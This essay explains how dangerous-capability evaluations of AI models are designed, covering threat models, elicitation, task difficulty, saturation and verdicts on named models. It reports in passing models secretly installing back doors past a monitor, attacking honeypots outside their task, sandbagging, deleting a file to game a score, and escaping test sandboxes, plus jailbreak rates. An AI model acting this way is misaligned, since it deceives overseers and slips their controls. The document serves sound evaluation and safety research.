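# Specifying dangerous-capability evaluations for AI: difficulty, elicitation and coverage in cyber, biological and scheming tests

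## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what is decided on its result?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or can help a person do it. These evaluations typically cover breaking into computer networks, making biological or chemical weapons, automating AI research, and scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the user intended. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which ties the company's tests to its safety measures, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers test their own models before release, and government bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute run other tests. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, who gets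 which functions, what filters to add, and how closely to guard the files that contain the model.

### Ability, tendency and safeguards

In this field, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. An occasional lucky success is not enough. The definition disregards refusals and reluctance because an attacker will work to get around them.

The second half of that definition is easy to overlook in practice. Anthropic (2026) gave its models an ordinary job and a second, harmful one to do in secret, such as installing a back door on a machine, while an automated monitor watched. On one test, when the monitor could not read the model's reasoning, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Part of the difference arose because Haiku often declined to try, so its 6% reflects willingness as well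 as ability and probably understates what it can do.

Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do, and they can rank models in the opposite order from capability tests. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and added honeypots, tempting targets outside the assignment, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, went after the honeypots in 56% of the tests, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. Yet OpenAI also rates Astra as much the better hacker. Using the honeypot result to measure danger would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order for any case in which a criminal directs the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that a honeypot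 can expose bad behaviour but cannot give robust evidence of good behaviour, because a model may recognise the test.

Safeguard tests measure how well refusals, filters and monitoring work. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (a jailbreak is an input written to get round a model's refusals). That figure is evidence of how hard Astra is to misuse, but it doesn't measure how much damage a person could do after getting past the safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is on general release, while Mythos 5.1 lacks the extra biology and cyber protections and is available only to approved customers. Anthropic ran its catastrophic-risk tests on Mythos 5.1 and applied the results to both.

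Ordinary benchmarks are hard to tell apart from dangerous-capability evaluations because the tasks can be identical. On one protein-design benchmark, Mythos 5.1 scored 46.0% and the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 42.4%. These scores rank the two models, but no score on the benchmark corresponds to a person being able to make a weapon. A dangerous-capability evaluation needs to link scores to dangerous abilities in this way. OpenAI tries to do this by setting an "indicative threshold" for each of its automated tests, which is a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level.

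Definitions of capability evaluation differ on whether to include uplift studies, in which people work with a model and researchers measure the effect of its help. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) leaves them out. Work on dangerous capabilities has to include them, because many harms depend on what a person could do with the model.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

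When a model breaks into a test machine, the evaluators know that it can do at least that, which Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call a lower bound on the model's abilities. But the solution may have been in the training data, a worry that led OpenAI to build a new test after Astra scored 100% on a public one. Success on a practice task is also evidence of real-world ability only to the extent that the task resembles real conditions.

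A failure has many more possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, lacked a tool that an attacker would have given it, deliberately done badly (sandbagging), or been unlucky. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, it will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, and an evaluator who stops there will record a zero. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

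Poor tools can hide far more of a model's capability than bad luck can. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a class of software flaws called buffer overflows. When a later effort, Project Naptime, gave the same model better software tools, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. That model is long out of date, but the same problem can still occur, and evaluators could not have known from the 5% score alone that it was a bad measurement.

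Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like this that testing cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do, because evaluators have no principled way to know that they have seen its best performance. The logic seems right, but it matters less than it appears to for misuse by people. As they acknowledge, evaluators need only be better than attackers at getting results out of the model. If a skilled team that can train the model further and has a version that never refuses cannot get useful help with an attack, an amateur using the chat interface probably cannot either. This argument fails once attackers have the same means, as they would if someone stole the model's files or the developer published them. It is also weak for attacks by states, whose skill is hard to estimate from public information. And it does not cover a model that acts on its own account, which might use abilities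 that no evaluator drew out.

OpenAI's framework accepts this point in principle, treating any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's capabilities. But it also lets the company's internal Safety Advisory Group conclude that a model lacks the dangerous ability and needs no further action if its automated test results stay below set thresholds. In practice, companies do rely on models failing these tests, so it is important to check how hard the evaluators tried to elicit the ability.

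### The working vocabulary

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a company fears that criminals could use its model to shut down hospital networks.

It begins with a *threat model*, which describes who could cause the harm, by what steps, and where the model would help. Here that might be a small gang with no expert hackers, which buys a stolen password for one machine and needs the model to get from there to the machines that hold patient records. Next the company sets a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards, tighten security or stop. It might choose "completes the whole attack on a well-defended network without human help".

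To test for this, engineers build a practice network and connect the model to it through a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A simple scaffold lets the model type a command, read the output and try again. *Elicitation* is the work of getting the model's best performance, through the scaffold, better prompts, repeated attempts or further training. Project Naptime's improvement from 5% to 71% came from elicitation.

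Suppose the model now completes the attack in four runs out of ten. A *human baseline*, the result people achieve on the same task, helps to judge whether that is a lot. If professional testers with the same tools and two days' time also manage four in ten, the model has reached professional level on this task. The Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), reports that models have outperformed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of abilities relevant to biological and chemical misuse. How much such a comparison means depends on which experts took the test and under what conditions.

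The company might also want a *rule-out evaluation*, a test chosen so that failing it is evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The hospital attack requires moving between two poorly defended machines, so a model that cannot do this after serious elicitation is unlikely to manage the whole attack. Anthropic uses this kind of reasoning for AI research. It expects a model able to replace its research staff to score 85% on a set of real engineering problems that its staff had solved. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, and Anthropic counts this as part of the evidence that the model cannot replace its research staff.

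As models improve, easy tests of this sort reach *saturation*, meaning scores are so high that the tests no longer separate models or rule anything out. Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench, the public test mentioned above. Bengio and colleagues list harder cyber evaluations among their research priorities.

Last, the company may act early. If it believes that a model becomes dangerous at 80% on its tests and adds safeguards at 60%, the 20-point gap is its *safety buffer*. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that companies can rely much on such buffers. A buffer works only if ability rises in steps small enough for a test to catch, and a new training method or scaffold could push a model past both thresholds at once.

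### Where the practice came from

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane and colleagues argued for dangerous-capability evaluations. Phuong and colleagues published the first broad suite of these tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). In 2025, Carro and colleagues cited the Shevlane paper among works that treat evaluations as evidence regulators can use to decide where to intervene.

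Companies meanwhile wrote the tests into their own rules. Anthropic first published its policy in September 2023, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), and promised to hold back models that could cause a catastrophe until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December of that year. These rules work mainly by pairing a capability threshold with a required response. In one version of its policy, for example, Anthropic set a threshold at significant help with weapons of mass destruction for people with basic technical training, and required any model that reached it to meet ASL-3, a fixed standard of misuse protection and security. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out that level of help and released the model under ASL-3. Law has since begun to play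 a part, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a further framework that relates its practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

### Two verdicts from September 2026

OpenAI's framework has two levels, *High* and *Critical*. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model opens a route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, High covers a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating entire operations against reasonably hardened targets. Critical covers a model that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human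 help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

In a post cited in its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its model Astra met the Critical threshold. It paused whatever internal work with the model did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, after further benchmarks and expert assessments, it concluded that Astra does meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI therefore began to restrict the work more than three weeks before it had a positive finding, because it could not rule the danger out.

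The 2025 text of the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model classified as Critical until it had specified safeguards of a matching standard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. The company judged them sufficient and released the model on 3 September, at first limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the new safeguards may also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

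Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model with *CB-1* capability can significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. *CB-2* concerns new weapons. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a model at this threshold as one that lets a well-resourced team replace the very specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon.

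Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capability. The CB-1 label is a precaution; the company wrote of Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes that threshold. The finding that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 rests largely on weaknesses that expert testers saw in the model's scientific work. Anthropic deploys Opus 5.5 with classifiers that screen for weapons-related requests in real time, and adds limits on biology research that could be used for good or harm. It does not apply those added limits to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which also carries the CB-1 label, so the label alone does not determine which safeguards apply. Anthropic also cites its finding on Opus 5.5 in concluding that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 fall short of CB-2, so a mistake about Opus 5.5 would carry over to those weaker models.

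How much to trust such verdicts depends first on whether the tests include the routes by which harm would really come (coverage) and whether passing or failing them is still informative about a strong model (difficulty). It also depends on whether the evaluators drew out as much of the model's ability as an attacker would (elicitation) and how they connect the score to a level of danger (interpretation). The verdicts are more credible if the evaluators settled all of this in a plan beforehand, since a company that picks its tests, number of attempts and threshold after seeing the scores can reach whichever verdict suits it.

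## Which dangers should be tested, and how is a threat turned into a task?

Evaluators often start with existing tasks, which may have little to do with the harm that worries them. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CSAW, a public hacking competition that several research teams have used to measure models' cyber ability. Some of its challenges test general computer science, such as finding a way through a maze, and a model could do well on them without being useful to a criminal. Gekker and colleagues, who work at Pattern Labs, a company that designs such tests, recommend starting with the decision the evaluation is meant to inform and the harm, and choosing tasks last.

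### From a harm to a task

Suppose the gang in the hospital attack plans to demand a ransom, and the model's developer wants to test for this danger.

Gekker and colleagues would first ask what the developer has to decide, because that determines what the evaluators can leave out. If the decision is whether to offer the model to the public with its hacking functions switched on, the tests have to cover what a paying customer could do with it over the next year or so. They can leave out a foreign intelligence service stealing the model's files, since that threat is relevant to a separate decision about security.

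The evaluators then name the actor and the harm precisely enough to build a test. The threat model "unskilled criminals disrupt hospitals" is too broad to test. Gekker and colleagues narrow a threat model into a *risk scenario* by adding particulars such as the type of target and the time available. Here, the scenario might be that four people without security training have one stolen staff password and two weeks to disrupt a hospital with commercial security software and nightly backups.

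Next they list the steps. The gang has to log in, find out what else is on the network, gain administrator rights, move from machine to machine until it reaches the patient records, disable the backups and lock the files. It has to do most of this without setting off an alarm.

For each step, the evaluators ask whether the gang could manage without the model. It can buy a password and software that locks files. It probably can't find its way unnoticed through an unfamiliar network, so a model's help would matter most there. Gekker and colleagues suggest testing abilities that remove a bottleneck, make up the hardest part of the work, or let attackers operate on a much larger scale. Scale is easy to overlook because a gang that can already attack one hospital learns nothing new from a model that attacks fifty at once, even though the harm is far greater.

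Which skills are scarce also depends on the attacker. In Gekker and colleagues' example, the attackers are software developers employed at a power plant or similar site. Researching the target from outside is not worth testing in that case, because insiders already know the site.

The evaluators can now choose a task to stand in for the scarce step. They might build a practice network with the security software that hospitals use, give the model one ordinary account, and ask it to fetch a marked file from the records server. They also have to decide whether to allow internet access, which every real attacker has but which may let the model look up a published solution. Scoring depends on the threat too. If the worry is a model that attacks on its own, only complete success counts, but if people are directing the model, partial success also matters because they may be able to do the rest themselves.

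One practice network is not enough, because small changes, such as a different code style, can alter a model's success rate. Gekker and colleagues recommend several overlapping tasks, so that a lucky or unlucky result on one stands out against the others.

Finally, the evaluators specify how the result will affect the decision. In the power-plant example, Gekker and colleagues set the threshold at code that spreads through the network and does damage in 10% of attempts. The hospital evaluators could use the same figure and restrict the hacking functions to vetted customers if the model reaches the server unnoticed in 10% of runs.

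Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, used a similar method for chemical and biological misuse. They assumed an attacker with a general scientific education but no specialist training or laboratory, who uses a commercial model through its ordinary interface. They divided the attacker's path into three stages: learning dangerous facts, getting round the model's refusals, and obtaining instructions that someone could act on. Across twelve commercial models, results at different stages were only weakly to moderately correlated (0.33 to 0.56). Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted persistent questioning, and when the most resistant models did give way, their answers were no less usable. Twelve models is a small sample for a correlation, and the second stage measures safeguards rather than ability. Still, the results are a reason to test the whole path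 rather than knowledge alone.

### Comparing models, testing bottlenecks and simulating attacks

In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common kinds of assessment. They differ in cost and in how much of the threat they reproduce.

A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged. If the new model does worse on hacking benchmarks than a model that proved safe without special safeguards, the developer can reasonably treat it as safe too. If the two are about equal and the older model was safe because of its safeguards, the new one needs similar safeguards. Such comparisons take days and rely mostly on automated tests. They are much less useful for a model that outscores every earlier one. The Forum warns that close to a threshold, a slightly higher score could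 mean the model is much more dangerous. Old benchmarks may also miss a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer.

Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capability, the ability to help substantially with novel chemical or biological weapons, rests partly on a comparison of this sort. Anthropic reports that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that conclusion but doubts that the method will give warning before a model does cross the threshold, because each model is only a modest improvement on the last. This is a good objection, because small improvements add up to a large one, which comparing each model only with its immediate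 predecessor would never show. Evaluators could reduce the problem by also comparing every new model with one fixed older model.

A *bottleneck assessment* tests a skill that experts think attackers lack, as the practice network does. If the model fails and the gang has no way around that step, the gang still can't carry out the attack, however widely the model spreads. The assessment takes between a few days and a couple of weeks. The Forum describes several ways it can mislead. The experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, or a model that fails with today's tools may pass with next year's. Attackers might also combine two models that would each fail alone, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out. A pass is not conclusive either, since the gang might cross the network and then fail to disable the backups. After a pass, the Forum suggests, developers can add safeguards as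 a precaution or run a fuller test.

That fuller test is a *threat simulation assessment*, which plays out a large part of the attack. Evaluators might recruit groups of people without security training, give the model to half of them, and compare how far each half gets into a mock hospital's computer systems. Biologists run similar trials with novices in laboratories. Evaluators can also test whether a model acting alone finds and exploits new security flaws from start to finish without guidance.

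Simulations don't depend on anyone guessing the right bottleneck, and they can estimate how much a model adds to the danger. They can also err in either direction. With few participants, noise may hide a real effect, while organisers who provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal remove obstacles that a real attacker would face. Because simulations cost so much, the Forum suggests running them periodically and applying the results to representative models. That is sensible, but judging any particular new model then depends on a comparison again.

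### What has to be true for a failed test to reassure?

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers who cite test results as evidence of safety should publish the assumptions behind them and defend each one to outside experts. They list three assumptions about existing models and seven about future ones.

The most basic assumption is that the evaluators have considered every important threat route. This is plausible for the hospital gang, because the evaluators need to find only the routes that unskilled criminals would find, and investigators know a good deal about how such people work. It is harder to defend for attacks by states. Barnett and Thiergart think it is harder still for a model acting on its own, which might notice routes that no person would. Gekker and colleagues describe a small case of this. Evaluators gave an AI system a debugging task and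 scored it on whether its output matched a certain file. The system deleted the file, output nothing, and got a nearly perfect score.

Evaluators can test for the routes to harm that they have thought of. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment, and most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used logins or files left outside the sandbox 3.1% of the time, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. This is a large improvement in how the model handles openings that Anthropic left on purpose, but it is much weaker evidence about how the model would handle openings that nobody at Anthropic has noticed.

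Barnett and Thiergart also require the stand-in task to be necessary for the harm, so that a model that can't do the task can't cause the harm either. The hospital test fails this condition if the gang can buy an administrator's password and skip most of the work of moving through the network. The assumption is safest for steps that every attacker must take, such as disabling the backups if the hospital could otherwise restore its files within a day, and weak for steps that attackers usually take but could avoid. If there is a way around a step, evaluators need to test that alternative too.

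The remaining assumption about existing models is that the evaluators drew out enough of the model's ability. This assumption is also easier to defend for misuse by people than for a model acting on its own.

For future models, developers rely on *precursor abilities*, lesser skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. Moving through two poorly defended machines is a precursor to moving through a hospital network. Developers plan to stop and add protections when a precursor appears. This works only if the dangerous ability requires the precursor and the precursor appears early enough.

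A model often plausibly needs a simpler ability before it can develop a dangerous one. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, a model will probably learn to write simple programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. They add that no one has a rigorous way to show that such requirements hold for abilities in general.

The assumption that a precursor ability will give early warning is less certain. Barnett and Thiergart express the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability as the extra computing power used in training, which must be large enough for a test to fall between the two. Nobody can predict the size of that gap, and both abilities might appear together if they have a common cause.

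Recent cyber results show how hard it is to judge how much a new model improves on an earlier one. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws, a seemingly small advance on the 81.3% that Opus 5.5 found with its safeguards off. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, described a larger gain, saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for flaws. The two comparisons use different earlier models, and Grinstead's is a partner's favorable account rather than a controlled experiment. If he is right, though, a margin that looks comfortable on the benchmark could disappear in a single release. Testing during training would help, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers already run light benchmarks at that stage to catch sudden jumps.

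Developers must also track everything that improves their models, including data quality and training methods, and use this information to make accurate forecasts. They are well placed to do the tracking but have no record of successful forecasts.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt the development of high-risk systems unless these assumptions very probably hold. They present this as a practical step towards transparency. But they also think several of the assumptions can't be justified at present, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would stop work on the most advanced models. Requiring developers to publish their assumptions would be useful even without the halt, because outsiders could challenge a specific statement such as "we assume that no attacker can buy an administrator's password".

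### Which domains do developers test?

The Frontier Model Forum lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies with published safety frameworks, and its account of usual practice describes its members in general. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety, with their major releases. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is an independent public record of safety tests. In the table, "named" means that OpenAI mentioned the ability in August 2026 when it discussed its Preparedness Framework. "Not named" means only that the ability was missing from that short list, and OpenAI may still test it.

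| Domain | Usual practice, 2025 (Frontier Model Forum) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Independent tracker (Gray Swan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Usual focus | Tested; reached Critical | Tested | Security, as a general risk |
| Biological and chemical | Usual focus | Named | Tested; treated as CB-1, not CB-2 | Tests of safeguards |
| Radiological and nuclear | Usual focus | Not named | Absent from the card's summary | Not a listed area |
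| Scheming and loss of control | Some developers assess it | Alignment tests | Alignment risk assessed as low | Tests of cheating on tasks |
| AI research | Usual focus | Named | Tested; far from replacing staff | Not a listed area |
| Persuasion | Not a usual focus | Not named | Tested in simulated influence campaigns | Harmful manipulation, as a catastrophic risk |

Radiological and nuclear weapons get less attention than the abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) suggests. The Forum counts them among the usual areas of focus, but the specialised benchmarks it lists cover biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and software.

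A company can test a danger without tying the result to a decision, as Anthropic did with persuasion. It had a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. This version did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports this result separately from the tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its summary gives no score at which the company would act.

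Two organisations may also test the same domain but measure different things. Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt to get past a model's safeguards obtains help with biological weapons. In November 2026 it reported rates of 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds are about how useful the help would be, which these rates don't measure.

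### What a list of domains hides

A test of a model working alone can miss what people achieve with its help. Anthropic had teams of experts work with Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific tasks, one of which involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to thezvi, 13 of the 16 participants in that task said they could not have finished it within 16 hours without the model. This was their own impression, and there was no comparison group. Anthropic also found that the model often misjudged how new an idea was or which technical details mattered. A specialist may catch such errors, so they need not stop a team of experts, even if they would stop a novice relying on the model or the model on its own.

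Attackers can also use *modified open weights*. When a developer publishes the files that contain a model, anyone can train away its refusals or teach it more about a dangerous subject. A comparison that finds the model safe because of its safeguards is then weak evidence, since attackers can remove them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing versions that rarely refuse, possibly with extra training in the dangerous skill. Judgments about open weights should be based on those modified versions. The developer also can't recall the files if better tools make the model more dangerous. Jin and colleagues tested only attackers who use a commercial service, so their results don't extend to open weights.

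Language can also matter. If the hospital is in Warsaw, the model has to understand Polish file names and staff messages, so a practice network entirely in English could overstate its ability. But the model may refuse less often if the attacker writes in a language that its safety training barely covered. Gekker and colleagues advise varying details that might affect performance, including the programming language, and the same reasoning applies to human languages.

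Tests timed for a public release can also come too late. The Frontier Model Forum thinks developers can wait until close to release to test for misuse by people with few resources, since that danger usually requires wide access. But a model that acts on its own, or one that a state might steal, can be dangerous before the company releases it.

AI research has the same problem, because a developer's own staff are the first to use a new model. In its verdict on Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of development. thezvi writes that in November METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerned an internal model from a later line than Mythos 5.2, the model Anthropic was then releasing. To measure how much AI had sped up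 Anthropic's research, an evaluator would have had to test the internal model.

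## How hard must the tasks be?

A task can match a real threat but be so easy that a developer learns little from the result. In 2024 the researcher Luca Righetti illustrated this by imagining the head of an AI company who wants to know whether a new model could teach an amateur to make a biological weapon.

### Why passing an easy test settles so little

The executive begins with a test of specialist knowledge, using questions that a web search won't answer. UK AISI had already built one, and the best models of the time did as well as biology PhD students who had an hour per question and could look up anything. But someone who knows a lot about viruses may still be unable to make one, because laboratory procedures often fail at first and have to be adjusted to the equipment at hand. So the company next tests whether the model can work out why an experiment went wrong. FutureHouse, a startup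 that applies AI to science, ran a test of this kind, and models did far worse than PhD-level researchers, so the executive feels able to release the model.

A year later, a new model passes. An amateur might still not know what to ask it, or might contaminate a sample while measuring a tiny volume of liquid. The company therefore runs a trial in a real laboratory and finds that the model helps amateurs. Critics can reply that the trial used a mild cold virus, which is easier to make than smallpox. They can also point out that most terrorists have no professional laboratory and would still have to obtain materials and plan an attack.

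Each objection is reasonable, but together they make the tests lopsided. A model that fails is probably safe, but when one passes, the developer just builds a harder test. Righetti feared that models would soon match experts on every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify a pause or much tighter security. Progress had already been fast, with UK AISI finding that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

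The evidence has often stayed ambiguous since then, but companies sometimes act on it anyway, as when Anthropic adopted precautionary weapons safeguards and OpenAI paused some work on GPT-6 Astra. Both measures were far less disruptive than a long halt to development, the kind of decision Righetti had in mind.

### A trial that might convince sceptics

Righetti proposed working backwards from a test that would justify very costly action. His gold standard is a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half have AI mentors and the rest have only the internet. Each participant gets $50,000, about three months, and access to a secure laboratory equipped like a garage. They have to find and adapt a procedure, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' identity checks and learn the practical skills by themselves. A large cash prize for anyone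 who succeeds gives participants a reason to try hard.

One objection to such a trial is its cost. If a model enabled 5% of novices to succeed, a trial with 20 people in the AI group would have a 36% chance of seeing no successes. With 50 people, the chance falls to 8%, but two groups of that size would need $5 million for the participants' budgets alone. The trial is also slow. If one had begun with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it would still have been running when Anthropic gave its verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November.

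There is also an ethical objection, because the organisers would be helping strangers learn to make viruses. Righetti suggests using a virus known to be defective, having an expert supervise, and giving the most sensitive steps, such as evading the screening of DNA orders, to a trusted team that works with law enforcement. These precautions make the trial safer, but giving those steps to another team means the trial no longer measures how hard novices would find them.

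It is also unclear who counts as a novice. Some people learn basic laboratory technique as school interns, and a violent group might recruit someone with a science degree. A trial of complete beginners would understate what such a group could do. But if the trial recruited biology graduates, participants might succeed both with and without the model, which would be alarming but would suggest that the model added little. Righetti acknowledges that people will disagree about who counts as a novice, which virus to choose, and whether drastic action should follow when 5% of participants succeed or only when 50% do.

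Parts of the proposal are practical, since researchers ran a laboratory trial with novices in 2026. Where the full version is impractical, Righetti suggests agreeing in advance on tests that are hard and realistic enough to justify action, with several levels of difficulty for different levels of danger.

### When an easier test is enough

The gold-standard trial is unnecessary for most models. If a model can't explain why a simple experiment failed, testing whether it can guide someone through a whole weapons project wastes money. Evaluators would also learn little, because a model could improve a lot and still score zero. They learn more from an easier test that the model partly passes.

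This approach is sound if the easier test will trigger before the model becomes dangerous and the full test is ready by then. A developer without a full test has to be prepared to stop until it has one.

Evaluators can be most confident that a trigger will come before a model is dangerous when the easier task is a simplified version of the dangerous one. A model that can't cross a practice network with the alarms switched off can't cross the same network undetected with them on. If the easier task is only related to the danger, like a quiz about hacking, nobody knows which score corresponds to a dangerous model, so the developer has to set the trigger low.

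The trigger also has to allow for progress between tests. METR tracks this progress with the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A developer that tests every three months should therefore expect one doubling between tests, and another if the full test takes three months to run. If a model becomes dangerous once it can do 16-hour hacking tasks, the easier test would have to trigger two doublings earlier, at about four hours.

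Even that does not allow for a sudden jump in capability. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. The approach also fails if weak tools or prompts lower the model's score, because the trigger then comes late. If a model passes the easier test before anyone has built the full one, the developer is again in the position that worried Righetti.

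### How evaluators measure difficulty

Asking experts to rate the tasks takes little effort, and it may be the only practical option for work that would take a person weeks. But experts tend to judge how hard a task is for people, which may differ from how hard it is for models. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as navigating websites, than for software and reasoning tasks.

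Human baselines replace these guesses with real results, but humans and models aren't always tested under the same conditions. In FutureHouse's test of failed experiments, the human experts could use tools and the models couldn't, which may partly explain the models' poor performance.

METR instead puts many tasks on one scale, using the time that people take to complete them. The method, set out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), has three steps. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then has a model attempt the same tasks, with six runs at each in recent evaluations. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as

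p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult the work is, and models usually finish it several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also cautions that the human times are those of someone new to the project, like a freelancer. An employee who knows the code could be much quicker. UK AISI has used time horizons to track models' hacking ability.

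### What happens when a suite runs out of hard tasks

To estimate the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time, evaluators need tasks both easier and harder than that level. When the model solves nearly every task, the estimate depends on its few failures, and the upper end becomes very uncertain. Saturation therefore makes the measurement unreliable well before any model scores 100%.

METR's suite reached this stage in early 2026. Of its 228 tasks, 31 were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. METR estimated a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from under 3 hours to about 12. Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated, and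 in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The choice of statistical method also matters more at this stage. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. A developer that had promised to act at a horizon of 40 hours could not have used this suite to show that its model was below that threshold.

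METR published results from harder tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, and warn in their full title that these abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and more that are open-ended. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Tasks like these let evaluators measure higher levels of ability, but people have to mark the answers, which is slower than an automatic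 check and more open to disagreement.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

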